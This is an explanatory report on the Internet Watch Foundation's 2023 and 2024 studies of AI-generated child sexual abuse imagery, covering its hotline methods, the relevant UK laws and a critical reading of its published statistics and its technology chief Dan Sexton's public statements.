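# Dan Sexton and the Internet Watch Foundation's July 2024 report on AI-generated child abuse imagery

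## The hotline, its technology chief and the first AI report of 2023

In July 2024 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and has it removed, updated a report it had published nine months earlier on imagery made with artificial intelligence. The IWF calls this imagery AI CSAM, meaning child sexual abuse material that someone has generated or edited with AI and that is criminal under UK law. For the update, *What has changed in the AI CSAM landscape?* (2024), analysts went back to a forum on the dark web (sites reachable only with special software that hides users and operators) and found more criminal images than before, with a larger share in the most severe legal category. They also found the first AI videos, and a growing amount of AI material on the open web, which ordinary browsers can reach. The charity's press release, *AI-generated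 videos of child sexual abuse a 'stark vision of the future'* (2024), led with the videos. A news story of the same day, which the IWF posted on its site as *More AI-generated child sex abuse material is being posted online* (2024), led with the growing amount. How well either finding is supported depends on how the IWF counts, and it does most of its counting in its hotline.

### From a report to a removal

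The hotline's basic unit is the report, which is one item to check, usually a webpage. A page may hold one image or thousands, so the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of images.

Some reports come from members of the public, police forces, technology companies and hotlines in other countries. Analysts create the rest from their own searches, which the IWF has had legal permission to conduct since 2014. According to the IWF's *Where Our Reports Come From*, the hotline assessed 451,210 reports in 2025, 64% of them from its own searches. Analysts confirmed criminal material in about 15% of the 153,485 external reports and in all but 121 of the 287,273 they had created themselves. The gap is mostly because analysts create a report after finding something criminal, and the few exceptions include pages that vanished before anyone could process them. The hotline's total can therefore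 rise because the charity searches harder, even if what is online has not changed. In its 2024 update, the IWF said public reports were more likely to reflect how often people come across AI-generated content.

The hotline's remit covers publicly accessible parts of the internet, including the open web and the dark web. It leaves peer-to-peer networks, encrypted chats and most material behind payment barriers to the police, as the Internet Watch Foundation explained in its first AI report, *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023).

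A person looks at every report. The IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*, which accompanies its 2025 figures, lists 17 hotline analysts, who search for material and judge pages against UK law, and 14 assessors, who grade individual images and videos. "Assessed" means only that an analyst has reviewed the report. It becomes "actioned" once the analyst has confirmed criminal material and taken steps to remove it. Staff need legal protection even to view the images, because English courts have held that knowingly downloading an indecent image counts as "making" it, which is an offence. A memorandum between prosecutors and police chiefs recognises the IWF as an authority for this work, according to the charity's *Our MOU, the law and assessing content*.

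The next step depends on where the server is. If it is in the UK, the IWF checks with the police for a live investigation and sends the host a takedown notice, which the host must obey. The material is often gone within hours. But according to the IWF's *How we assess & remove content*, over 99% of what it found in 2025 was on servers abroad. Most of those countries have a hotline in INHOPE, an international network, and the IWF passes the report to the local hotline. For American servers, it can alert the hosting company and the American hotline at the same time. Where no hotline exists, the report goes through Britain's National Crime Agency and Interpol to the local police. If the material is still up after a grace period, the IWF contacts the foreign host itself. Meanwhile, according to *Hotline assessment overview*, it adds the page's address to a list for blocking.

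Removing a page does not remove other copies of the same image, and for those the IWF relies on hashes. An assessor grades each still image and records the age and sex of each child in it. For a video, the assessor records only the severity and whether it belongs to a tracked type such as AI-generated material, partly to spare the assessor who has to watch it. The grading software then computes a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets a company recognise and block other copies without anyone viewing them again. A hash list covers only material that someone has already graded, so it does not include newly generated images. In the 2023 report the IWF left open whether large quantities of AI images would weaken such lists.

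### Dan Sexton

Dan Sexton, who joined the IWF as chief technology officer in February 2021, is responsible for the grading software. He previously ran computing services for the University of Cambridge's engineering department, and before that worked in local government and commercial software. His IWF staff profile, *Dan Sexton*, lists IT, cybersecurity, software development and the compliance and quality assurance team among his duties. The quality checkers matter for the statistics because they check the grading, and the IWF deliberately has them answer to Sexton rather than to the person who runs the hotline.

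In a 2021 interview with Tech Monitor, a technology news site, Sexton described a small team of three infrastructure staff and four developers, who kept the most sensitive material on a network cut off from the internet. In one of their main projects, Sexton wanted the software to recognise when an image was almost identical to one that analysts had already graded, and to copy the grade across. His team was also looking at classifiers, machine-learning programs that estimate what an image contains, to reduce the amount of assessment people had to do. When an image showed several children, the software used to record details of only the youngest, but the team has since changed this. According to the IWF's *Tech R&D*, the new version let assessors record 70,898 children in 2024 whom the old one would have missed.

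The other half of Sexton's job is representing the IWF to technology companies, police forces and governments. He told Tech Monitor that he enjoyed translating technical matters for a field full of policy specialists. In March 2025 he gave evidence to the parliamentary committee on the Crime and Policing Bill, according to the charity's *Highlights of the year*. When he explains an IWF finding to a journalist, he knows unusually well how the number was produced, but he also speaks for an organisation that campaigns for changes in the law. Both facts matter when reading his statements.

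Sexton appears to have still been in the post in late 2026. The IWF's undated page *Our Executive Team* lists him as chief technology officer under the chief executive, Kerry Smith. Bridgehead Communications' index of press quotations, *chief technology officer at the IWF*, has an entry for the holder of that title from 27 August 2026. On 10 November 2026, the IWF announced that it was hiring a Chief Technology and Product Officer, a new role that combines product and technology leadership. The announcement alone is not evidence about Sexton's plans or position.

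### Two laws and three categories

British law dealt with computer-made images of abuse long before AI image generators existed. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photographs of children, and a 1994 amendment extended it to the "pseudo-photograph". Section 7 of the Act defines this as any image that "appears to be a photograph", whether made by computer or by other means. The image need not involve a real child. If the predominant impression is that the person shown is under 18, the law treats the image as showing a child.

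A later law, the *Images of children* chapter of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, covers images that nobody would mistake for photographs, such as drawings and cartoons. Possessing a "prohibited image" of a child carries up to three years in prison. The prosecution must prove more than indecency. The image must be pornographic, its content must match a list in the statute, and it must be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene.

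The same image cannot fall under both laws, because the 2009 Act expressly excludes indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs. For an image generated entirely by AI, then, everything turns on whether it looks like a photograph. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, suggests a practical test: would the image, if printed, look like one? If so, prosecutors should treat it as one, however its maker produced it. (The 1978 Act has an extra rule for altered material. An image derived from a photograph or pseudo-photograph counts as a photograph even if it no longer resembles one.)

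As image generators improve, the same scene moves from the 2009 Act to the 1978 Act only because the picture is more convincing. Under the 1978 Act, the prosecution has less to prove and the sentences are longer. The share of criminal AI images that analysts class as pseudo-photographs is therefore a measure of realism, but a rough one, because people have to judge each image. The analysts who did so for the 2023 report found it hard, and one thought it "odd to question the realness of something that you know isn't real". The IWF noted that this difficulty could be an argument for merging the two laws, but did not recommend it. It also pointed out that no British court had yet settled how to sentence someone for AI-generated pseudo-photographs, and that a judge might be more lenient on the ground that no actual child had been harmed.

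Severity is a separate question from realism. Since April 2014 the Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for judges, has sorted indecent photographs into these categories:

| Category | Legal definition |
|---|---|
| A | Penetrative sexual activity, sexual activity with an animal, or sadism |
| B | Non-penetrative sexual activity |
| C | Other indecent images |

Each image gets only the highest grade that applies. The categories are part of the law on photographs, so the severity figures in the IWF's AI studies cover pseudo-photographs but not prohibited images.

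### One forum in September 2023

The hotline began recording AI CSAM in May 2023. Between 24 May and 30 June, analysts investigated 29 reports of suspected AI material and confirmed seven, according to the IWF's *Prime Minister must act on threat of AI as IWF 'sounds alarm'* (2023). Sexton was already warning that such images could take analysts' time away from real children. Susie Hargreaves, then chief executive, said the charity was "not currently seeing these images in huge numbers". The number of reports stayed low all year. The IWF actioned 51 reports of AI CSAM in 2023, 42 with imagery covered by the law on photographs and nine with prohibited images. For comparison, it had found more than 255,000 webpages of child sexual abuse material in 2022.

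But the early reports prompted the analysts to search for themselves, and they found far more on the dark web. For the October 2023 report, they counted the AI images that users posted in September on one forum dedicated to child sexual abuse material.

| Stage | Images |
|---|---|
| AI-generated images posted | 20,254 |
| Selected as most likely to be criminal, and assessed | 11,108 |
| Criminal pseudo-photographs | 2,562 |
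| Criminal prohibited images | 416 |

The 9,146 images that the analysts set aside either showed no children or were clearly not criminal. Twelve analysts spent a combined 87.5 hours on the remainder, or about 28 seconds an image. They judged 27% of these, 2,978 images, to be criminal, and 86% of the criminal images looked enough like photographs to fall under the 1978 Act. The IWF's press release, *'Worst nightmares' come true* (2023), adds that 564 were in Category A. That is 22% of the pseudo-photographs, and the 2024 update compared its own figure with this one.

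These numbers show that thousands of realistic AI CSAM images existed by September 2023. They don't measure how common such images were on the internet as a whole, since the analysts had picked a forum devoted to abuse material. They also can't be compared directly with the hotline's 51 reports, because those mostly count webpages rather than images. A single month of data can't show a trend, either. The IWF was fairly careful about these limits, writing that AI material made up a small part of the hotline's normal work, that it was too early to know whether generative AI marked a step change, and that time would tell "whether this trickle becomes a flood".

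Sexton was less cautious in public. "What we're starting to see is this explosion of content," he said in Fortune's *Child sex abuse images generated by AI risk flooding the internet* (2023). The study could not show that the amount of content was growing, because the IWF had no earlier count of the forum to compare it with. His other main point, that the harm was already happening, was much better supported. The analysts had found new images of children whose abuse dated from years before, and Sexton spoke of a "massive demand" for more of them. This is also the best answer to the idea that AI imagery has no victims, because some of the children in it are real and have already been abused.

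Sexton thought companies that keep their image generators under their own control had been more successful at blocking misuse. He did not know how to prevent misuse of openly available software because, as he told Fortune, nobody can regulate what people do on their own computers.

Sexton was more hopeful in *Our CTO*, his essay for the IWF's account of 2023. He wrote that arguably no technology could affect the charity's work as much as AI, and he meant this partly as good news, because classifiers might detect abuse images that no one had seen before. He also hoped that the Online Safety Act, which Parliament had passed that autumn, would lead every regulated platform to block the images that the IWF had hashed, including AI-generated ones. That would stop known images from circulating again, but it would not by itself stop new ones, because a person at the IWF or elsewhere would still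 have to find and grade each one before its hash could be added to any list.

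## The second forum study: how much more realistic and severe the images had become

For its 2024 update, the Internet Watch Foundation returned to the forum it had studied in September 2023. It collected all 13,906 AI-generated images that users had posted between 9 March and 7 April 2024 and that were still online. Removing duplicates left 12,148 images. Twelve analysts assessed all of them, whereas in 2023 analysts had assessed only the images most likely to be criminal.

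| | September 2023 | March–April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI images posted | 20,254 | 13,906 |
| Images assessed | 11,108 | 12,148 |
| Criminal pseudo-photographs | 2,562 | 2,985 |
| Criminal prohibited images | 416 | 527 |
| All criminal images | 2,978 | 3,512 |
| Non-criminal, did not look like a photograph | 1,634 | 651 |
| Other non-criminal images | 6,496 | 7,985 |

Analysts found that 29% of the images they assessed in 2024 were criminal. Most of the non-criminal images (6,486) showed children but did not meet the legal threshold. The rest showed adults or people whose age the analysts could not determine, did not look like photographs, or fell outside the charity's remit.

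The non-criminal images of children varied widely, so IWF analysts sorted them again by whether a reasonable person would consider them sexually exploitative. The analysts put 2,980 images, or 42%, in that category. The IWF concluded that most of these non-criminal images were not exploitative when judged apart from where users had posted them.

### What the 90% figure counts

The most widely repeated finding was about realism. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's press release, 90% of the images assessed were convincing enough to fall under the same law as real photographs of abuse. This is a share of all the images assessed, not of the abuse images alone, but even people close to the study misread it. CameraForensics had helped the IWF analyse the images' metadata. In the company's interview *Unveiling the challenges of AI-generated CSAM* (2024), its specialist Shaunagh Downing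 described the 90% as a share of AI-generated child sexual abuse images.

The 90% figure is a share of all the images the analysts assessed, most of which were legal. Of the 12,148 images, 527 were prohibited images and 651 were non-criminal ones that did not look like photographs. The remaining 10,970 make up 90% of the total. The same calculation for 2023 gives 9,058 of 11,108, or 82%, which the IWF uses for comparison. Of the 10,970 realistic images in 2024, 7,985 were not criminal. The body of the IWF's update includes the necessary qualification that these images looked enough like photographs to count as pseudo-photographs "if criminal", but the press release left those two words out.

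Separating the criminal images from the rest changes the results considerably. The IWF published the first row below, and the other two are calculated from its counts.

| Share that looked like photographs | September 2023 | March–April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All assessed images | 82% | 90% |
| Criminal images only | 86% | 85% |
| Non-criminal images only | 80% | 92% |

The realistic share of criminal images barely changed, from 2,562 of 2,978 in the first study to 2,985 of 3,512 in the second. The whole rise from 82% to 90% came from non-criminal images. The IWF described the ratio of pseudo-photographs to prohibited images as close to the earlier one. It also said, fairly, that the fall in unrealistic non-criminal images gave "some support" to claims of increasing realism, which is a much weaker conclusion than the headline.

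Even the rise among non-criminal images may not be real, because analysts set aside 9,146 images in 2023 and nobody recorded how realistic they were. If all of them had looked like photographs, the 2023 share would have been 18,204 of 20,254, or about 90%, and there would have been no rise. If only half had, the 2023 share would have been about 67%, and the true rise would have been much larger than the IWF reported.

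The criminal images could still have been improving, because analysts judged only whether an image appeared to be a photograph. One that barely passed in 2023 counted the same as a flawless one in 2024. The IWF also pointed out that the share that passes will probably never reach 100%, because some people prefer cartoon styles. With about 85% of criminal images already passing, much of the remainder may reflect taste, in which case better software would hardly change the figure.

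The claim that most AI CSAM looked like photographs is much safer than the claim that the share was rising. It holds in both studies, and the hotline's separate figures agree with it. In 2024, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's annual data, 7,063 of the 7,644 criminal AI images and videos that the hotline actioned were realistic enough for analysts to treat them like real imagery. That is about 92%, and it does not include the forum. (It isn't a neutral sample either. In 2023 the IWF wrote that its analysts generally directed their own searches at photographic material rather than at prohibited images.)

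### The rise in Category A

The evidence on severity is better. The grades apply only to pseudo-photographs, so the images set aside in 2023 as clearly non-criminal affect it much less.

| Category | September 2023 | March–April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A (most severe) | 22% | 32% |
| B | 22% | 22% |
| C | 56% | 46% |

Category A images rose from 564 to 955, an increase of 69%. They accounted for 391 of the net increase of 423 pseudo-photographs, or more than nine-tenths. Category C images fell slightly, from 1,439 to roughly 1,370.

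The share of images in Category A rose from 22% to 32%, an increase of ten percentage points, or about 45%. Some later accounts understated this. CameraForensics described a 10% increase in Category A images, and Police Professional's *New laws to crack down on AI-generated child sex abuse materials* said their prevalence had risen "by ten per cent".

The IWF attributed the rise to better technology and more skilled users. Much Category A material shows complex scenes with several people, which image generators had long handled less well than images of one person. In the press release, an IWF analyst using the pseudonym Alex called the result "an indication of rapid advances in technology and expertise." The IWF's update says the increase "could indicate" such advances where it presents the figures, but its summary of key findings treats the increase as a reflection of them.

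Better software is a plausible explanation, but the figures would look the same if only the people posting had changed. The IWF acknowledged that large batches of images in both studies came from the same few people, and that the regular posters in 2024 were not quite the same as in 2023. A ten-point difference in samples this large would be far beyond chance if each image were an independent draw, but people post images in batches, and one person's preferences can determine the grade of a whole batch. In the second study, threads that received any AI images received an average of 131, so the 391 extra Category A images are equivalent to about three such threads.

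In its first study, in 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation compared the forum's AI images with all the criminal imagery it had graded the year before and found nearly the same mix of severity. Category A, the most severe, made up 22% of the forum's AI images and 20% of the imagery overall. The foundation therefore questioned the view that AI imagery tends towards the most extreme material, at least on that forum. By spring 2024, the Category A share of the forum's AI images was well above that earlier level.

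They were also close to what the hotline later recorded elsewhere. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, a page covering 2024 and 2025, puts 33% of criminal AI still images in Category A, compared with 23% of material not made with AI. The 23% apparently also refers to still images, although the page seems to have swapped its labels for images and videos. The 33% figure makes it less likely that the forum's 32% was an anomaly, but it doesn't show whether the share was rising between the two forum studies, or why.

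Sexton summed up the study for NBC News, in a story that Citi Newsroom republished: "Realism is improving. Severity is improving." He also called it a trend. The forum data support his claim about severity, although two measurements six months apart can show only a difference, not a trend. He may well have been right that the images were becoming more realistic, since his colleagues had examined thousands of them, but the criminal images in the study don't show it. The realistic share among them was, if anything, a percentage point lower.

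### More criminal images among fewer posts

The forum study is sometimes treated as evidence that AI CSAM was spreading quickly. The totals point both ways. Users posted 31% fewer AI images in the second period than in the first, while the number of criminal ones rose by 18%. (NBC News gave the increase as 17%, which could be the same figure with its decimals dropped, or the rise in pseudo-photographs alone.)

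As a share of everything users posted, criminal images rose from about 15% in 2023 to about 25% in 2024. This suggests a bigger shift towards criminal material than the IWF's own percentages do. Analysts judged 27% of the assessed images to be criminal in 2023 and 29% in 2024, but the 27% is a share of images they had already picked out as suspicious. Comparing shares of all posts is fairer, although the 2024 total still includes duplicates and the criminal count does not.

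*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), a research paper on the harms of this imagery, overlooks this difference and applies the 27% to all of the more than 20,000 images posted in September 2023. That would mean about 5,500 criminal images, but analysts had found 2,978.

The 18% rise may be too high or too low because the two studies differed in method. In 2023 the analysts may have set aside some criminal images by mistake, which would make the rise look too large. It would take 534 such mistakes to erase the rise, or about 6% of the 9,146 images set aside. That error rate seems high, given why the analysts set the images aside, but nobody went back to check. The IWF also removed duplicates before assessing the 2024 images but described no such step in 2023, when the assessed and excluded images add up exactly to the number posted. If some of the criminal images in 2023 were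 repeats, the real rise was larger than 18%. An increase therefore seems likely, but its size is quite uncertain.

Users also spread the images over more threads, 106 instead of 74, and the average number per thread fell by about half, from 274 to 131. The IWF took this to mean that people were generally sharing smaller and more carefully chosen sets. If so, the fall in the total number of images posted is weak evidence of declining interest, because people who post only a selection of the images they generate may be generating as many as before.

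Views were the study's closest measure of audience. AI threads that users started during each study period drew 261,920 views in 2023 and 319,141 in 2024, a rise of 22%. The IWF concluded that, if views are some guide to interest, interest on this forum had increased slightly. It had no data on how many people viewed the threads, so it could not say whether more people had become interested or the same people were looking more often. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports a 22% increase in "engagement" with AI threads on forums, but the figure covers only page views on a single forum.

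### How far one forum can stand for the rest

The IWF acknowledged that the study's main limits were that it covered a single forum, whose users generally preferred less severe imagery and imagery of girls, and that a few people had supplied much of the material. The 2023 study had the same limits, and the IWF had suggested then that the findings be tested on a forum with different preferences. Returning to the same forum made it much easier to compare results over time, but the IWF learned nothing about other forums.

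If the forum's users always leaned towards less severe material, Category A might be more common elsewhere, and 32% would be a poor estimate for the dark web in general. But a steady preference would not produce a rise from 22% to 32%, so it is no reason to doubt that severity on this forum rose. The turnover among prolific posters is a more serious problem because it could produce such a rise. The metadata couldn't settle whether it did, because only 14% of the images had any that was useful, and the IWF thought these probably came from a few sets by a few people.

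The evidence still supports the claim that users of this forum were posting more severe criminal images in spring 2024 than in the previous September. It also supports the claim that they were posting more criminal images overall, though the size of that increase is less certain. Neither result measures how fast AI CSAM is growing on the dark web, let alone on the internet as a whole.

Some evidence from other forums also suggests that interest was growing. In *Unveiling AI's Threats to Child Protection* (2025), Kokolaki and Fragopoulou, who work at the Greek foundation behind the hotline SafeLine, used a database of text from dark web forums to count posts related to AI. They found 1,325 in 2022, 9,204 in 2023 and 15,425 in 2024. The last increase is 68%, but the posts came from 10 forums in 2023 and 14 in 2024, and the average per forum rose by only about 20%. The counts cover written posts,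 so they don't show how many images people shared or how many of those were criminal. They do make it unlikely that the growing interest the IWF saw was limited to one forum.

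## The open web, the first videos and the hotline's workload in July 2024

The forum study covered one site on the dark web. For the open web, the IWF used the hotline's ordinary records. The IWF says its analysts identified AI-generated content of some kind in 375 reports between April 2023 and March 2024. They confirmed criminal AI CSAM in 70 of them, or 19%. Nearly all of the 375 reports led to pages on the open web.

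Most of the reports came from the public, and most of what the public reported was legal. People reported websites that generate pornography, services that turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, and chatbots with underage characters, which fall somewhat outside the IWF's remit. The hotline also receives reports from people about sexual images of themselves. In 2023, 17 of these reports involved images that were fake or edited with AI, and many of the 17 came from children.

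### What the hotline can and can't see

The 375 reports are good evidence that AI material was present on the publicly accessible internet. The IWF also treated them as "some evidence" that it was spreading there, but they can't show that it was moving there from the dark web, because almost everything the hotline confirms is on the open web anyway. The IWF's *Reports analysis* gives a total of 275,652 pages confirmed as criminal in 2023. The IWF listed only 335 dark web addresses among them, about 0.1%.

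This is largely because of how reports reach the hotline. Most people never visit the dark web, so they report what they come across on the open web. The hotline's figures could look the same if AI material had been on the open web all along, or had spread on the open and dark web at once. To detect a move, the IWF would have had to count material on both repeatedly, with the same search effort each time. Analysts counted twice on only one forum, where criminal AI images had increased, so nothing suggests that the material was leaving the dark web. The IWF still called dark web forums its main source of intelligence on many aspects of AI CSAM.

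The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found criminal AI images on commercial sites on the open web, where sellers were using them in place of images of real children. Its 2023 report had described four examples of people selling AI-generated images of children. In July 2024, Susie Hargreaves, then its chief executive, said the charity was starting to see more AI material on commercial abuse sites. The IWF gave no figure for this and would struggle to produce a good one, because its remit excludes most material behind payment barriers.

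In March 2024, analysts also took action on the first UK-hosted page containing AI CSAM. The discovery mattered mainly because British hosts must obey takedown notices. One page does not indicate the scale of the problem, and British servers hosted only 288 of the pages the hotline confirmed in 2023, or about one in a thousand.

### "Gradual and not exponential"

AI content was a small share of what the hotline handled. The IWF published the first two shares below, and the third is calculated from its annual figures.

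| 2023 | Involving AI | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports (AI content of any kind) | 220 | 392,660 | 0.06% |
| Reports from the public (AI content of any kind) | 201 | 123,667 | 0.16% |
| Confirmed criminal pages (AI CSAM) | 51 | 275,652 | 0.02% |

The IWF considered public reports the better guide to how often people encounter AI content, and about one in 600 of those reports involved it. The share was even lower at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, where about 4,700 of more than 36 million reports in 2023 involved generative AI. The IWF pointed out that the two organisations collect and process reports differently, so the shares aren't directly comparable.

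The Internet Watch Foundation counted 279 reports with AI content in 2023 in its annual data, but gives 220 elsewhere. The higher figure would raise the share from 0.06% to 0.07%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

Two other problems could make AI material look rarer than it was. The IWF acknowledged in 2023 that analysts might miss some realistic AI images while processing reports, and those would never enter the statistics. It also found that people were more likely to share AI CSAM in large batches than almost any other type of material, which makes a count of pages an even poorer guide than usual to the number of images.

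The hotline received 375 reports of AI content in the twelve months to March 2024, including 220 from April to December 2023. The other 155 came between January and March 2024, so the monthly average roughly doubled, from about 24 to about 52. Part of the rise may reflect a slow start, since the hotline only began recording AI CSAM systematically in May 2023.

The IWF had counted 15 confirmed criminal AI reports by its October 2023 report and 51 by the end of the year, so analysts confirmed about 36 in the last months of 2023. If the total was 70 by the end of March 2024, they confirmed only 19 in the first three months of that year. These totals come from separate publications and may not match exactly, but they don't suggest that criminal AI reports were accelerating that spring.

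The IWF concluded in the update that the rise of AI content had been "gradual and not exponential". It said generative AI had not yet become mainstream in either adult pornography or child abuse material, and suggested that the technical skill and hardware needed might partly explain why. "Gradual" seems a fair description of the year, but the claim that growth was not exponential is a bit too strong, because exponential growth also looks gradual at first and a dozen small monthly counts can't rule it out.

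In the press release, by contrast, the Internet Watch Foundation opened by calling the rate of progress "frightening". The two statements don't strictly conflict, because "frightening" referred to how quickly the imagery was improving, and further down the same release the charity described a "steady increase" in reports. But someone who read only the opening could easily have concluded that the number of cases was rising very rapidly. The update contains no evidence of that, although analysts confirmed 74 criminal AI reports in the following six months, more than in the previous twelve, according to the IWF's *Public exposure to ‘chilling’ AI child sexual abuse images and videos increases* (2024).

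### The first videos

The nine AI videos on the dark web forum were all partially synthetic, meaning that someone had used AI to alter a real video. Analysts had found none there six months earlier. Nine is very few compared with the 13,906 AI images users posted in the same period, and one or two people could have been responsible for all the videos. The increase from none to nine is therefore weak evidence of how fast such videos were spreading.

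The videos in the July 2024 report are evidence of what people could already do. Some were altered adult pornography, while others were recordings of real abuse to which someone had added another child's likeness. The second kind harms both children. Alex, the pseudonymous IWF analyst, said that even experts could find partially synthetic videos very difficult to tell from unaltered ones, and that analysts sometimes knew the difference only because they recognised the victim.

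Videos generated entirely by AI were rarer and much cruder. The IWF knew of a handful lasting about 20 seconds, according to The Guardian's *AI advances could lead to more child sexual abuse videos, watchdog warns* (2024). The example in the press release came from the open web, not the forum. Analysts judged it criminal, but it had obvious technical faults and would not have passed for a real recording.

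The nine videos were probably not the first AI videos the IWF had seen. It announced in July 2024 that the first ones were "now in circulation", but noted in the same update that its analysts had found others on dark web forums before these nine. Its October 2023 report had already mentioned short AI videos, while a later page, *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, dates the IWF's first encounter to early 2024. The IWF may not always have counted very short moving images as videos. It is safer to say only that AI videos had reached a forum that had none in September 2023.

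Sexton told The Guardian, "tentatively", that "if it follows the same trends, then we will see more videos", and that they could also be more realistic. He was referring to the trends in still images, which had become more common as the technology improved and more people gained access to it. He told NBC News, in the story that Citi Newsroom republished, "We've yet to see realistic-looking, fully synthetic video of child sexual abuse." He warned of danger if mainstream video technology improved and people who wanted to use it illegally then gained access to the improvements.

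Sexton's colleagues were more confident, writing in the IWF's update that openly available software would "inevitably follow" the most advanced commercial systems. They wrote that AI CSAM might reach a "watershed moment" once the public had access to fast AI video, and noted that still images had looked just as artificial two years earlier.

The comparison with still images was reasonable but far from conclusive. Generating a video generally takes more computing power than generating a single picture, so if skill and hardware had limited the spread of AI images, they could have limited video for longer. Sexton gave no date or number, which makes his forecast hard to fault but not very informative about timing. He was right about the direction. The hotline's count of photorealistic AI videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, though the Internet Watch Foundation says the total depends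 partly on where its analysts look.

### Searching for children who do not exist

Sexton had set out his main concern about workload in July 2023, when the hotline had confirmed only seven pages of AI CSAM. He said in a statement published by the Internet Watch Foundation that analysts always give priority to identifying and helping to protect a child when they can. If AI images became indistinguishable from real ones, he said, analysts could "waste precious time" trying to help the police find children who do not exist, and real victims "could fall between the cracks".

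Chris Farrimond of the National Crime Agency, which leads Britain's work against serious and organised crime, similarly thought that more AI material could greatly affect police resources and slow the identification of real children. AI-generated content was then appearing in "a handful of cases", while the agency and its police partners were safeguarding about 1,200 children a month.

Sexton's argument assumes that the images are realistic, that analysts have no other way to tell that a child is fictional, and that they spend a substantial amount of time before giving up. Three months later, the Internet Watch Foundation published a reason to doubt that this would happen often at the hotline. It called the risk of referring virtual children to the police "low" because analysts make a referral only if they have identifying information, such as a name, a school or an area, which AI-generated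 images would usually lack.

This greatly weakens the argument as it applies to formal referrals. Analysts might still spend time looking for clues before deciding that there is nothing to refer. The problem is probably worse for the police, who may seize devices holding vast numbers of AI images and have to work out whether any of the children are real.

They could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real child as fictional. By October 2023, police had identified the first example of a perpetrator claiming that real images were AI-generated, and a check against the national database of abuse images had revealed where they came from. Wrongly dismissing a child in current danger seems worse than wasting time on a fictional one, but Sexton discussed only the wasted time in his statement.

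Sorting images perfectly into real and AI-generated would also not be enough to identify who needs help now. AI images can depict real victims of past abuse, and Sexton told NBC News that some of these victims were now adults. An investigator trying to find the child in an image of one of them would be looking for an adult. But a teenager who reports a fake image of themselves may need help immediately, especially as the IWF found that such reports seemed closely linked to blackmail.

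The IWF already labels the images it recognises as AI-generated so that the police can take this into account. In its 2023 report, it also discussed software that would estimate how likely an image was to be AI-generated. Even imperfect software could help investigators decide which cases to look at first. But if they relied on it too heavily, its errors could lead them to leave a real child's case until last.

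### Twenty-eight seconds, then thirty-nine

In the July 2024 update, the Internet Watch Foundation warned that AI "still has the potential to overwhelm resources". The hotline's figures show that this had not happened yet. It had confirmed 70 criminal AI reports in a year, while confirming more than 270,000 criminal pages annually. The only direct measurements of how much work AI images create came from the two forum studies.

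| | September 2023 | March–April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Images assessed | 11,108 | 12,148 |
| Combined analyst hours | 87.5 | 130.5 |
| Average time per image | 28 seconds | 39 seconds |

The average time per image rose by 36%. In the second study, the analysts also had to sort roughly 7,100 legal images of children into exploitative and non-exploitative ones, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that more realistic images were slowing them down.

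At the 2023 pace, assessing the 12,148 images would have taken about 96 hours, some 35 hours less than it did. If the IWF's total includes the extra sorting, as it appears to, about 18 more seconds for each of 7,100 images would account for the whole increase. That seems plausible for a judgement of this kind, particularly as the analysts also counted the children in the images they classed as exploitative. The IWF did not time the tasks separately, so its figures don't show whether the basic assessment became slower or faster.

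The 2023 analysts also left out clearly legal images, unlike those in the second study. These easy cases should have lowered the second study's average grading time, so a real slowdown might not show in the figures. Neither study timed the grading of ordinary photographs for comparison.

Some analysts said in 2023 that AI images took longer to grade than other material. They explained that visual errors made some images hard to interpret, and they asked colleagues for second opinions on the strangest ones. Choosing between the two laws also took time. Better image generators should reduce both problems by producing fewer errors and borderline cases. Grading could therefore become quicker even as it becomes harder to tell whether a real child needs help.

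Analysts in the second study spent 130.5 hours assessing 30 days of posts on one forum, which is most of a month's work for one full-time analyst. Assessing ten similar forums every month in the same way would take eight or nine people. That is more than a quarter of the hotline's analysts and assessors in 2025, who already had hundreds of thousands of other reports to deal with. Most of the extra time would be spent on legal images, since analysts found only 29% of the images in the second study to be criminal.

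## What the counts, the hotline and the law showed from late 2024 to December 2026

Between April and September 2024, the hotline acted on 74 reports of AI CSAM, 58 from the public and 16 found by its analysts. All but one led to the open web, as does nearly everything the hotline confirms. The monthly average had doubled, from about six reports to about 12. The IWF announced a 6% increase, which understated the growth because it compared six months with the previous 12.

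A much bigger jump followed. The hotline actioned 245 AI reports in 2024. Analysts had apparently confirmed 19 by the end of March and 74 in the next six months, so roughly 150 must have come between October and December. The counts alone don't show why. More people may have been posting AI material, and analysts may also have started searching somewhere new.

The Internet Watch Foundation reported a 380% increase in 2024, from 51 reports to 245. Those totals include prohibited images. Reports of imagery realistic enough to fall under the law on photographs rose 360%, from 42 to 193. For 2025 the charity compared only realistic imagery and reported 491, an increase of 154% from 193. Comparing 491 with 245 would wrongly give an increase of 100%, because the 245 also includes prohibited images.

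In July 2025 the IWF (2025) reported AI material on 210 webpages in the first half of that year, up from 42 in the first half of 2024, a rise it put at 400%. If these figures, like the annual totals, cover only realistic imagery, subtracting them from those totals leaves 151 reports in the second half of 2024 and 281 in the second half of 2025. The half-yearly counts would then be 42, 151, 210 and 281. On these numbers, most of the 400% rise came by the end of 2024, and reports then grew by 30% to 40% every six months, enough to nearly double in a year.

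AI reports remained a very small share of the reports the hotline confirmed. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gives 312,030 confirmed reports of all kinds in 2025, up from 291,730. About 0.16% involved realistic AI imagery, compared with 0.07% the year before.

### More videos, fewer still images

In January 2026 the IWF announced a 26,362% rise in realistic AI videos, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025 (*AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels*, 2026). It later raised the 2025 count to 3,443, and its summary of a March 2026 report gives the rise as 26,385%. The three extra videos added 23 percentage points because the 2024 base was only 13, which makes the percentage close to meaningless.

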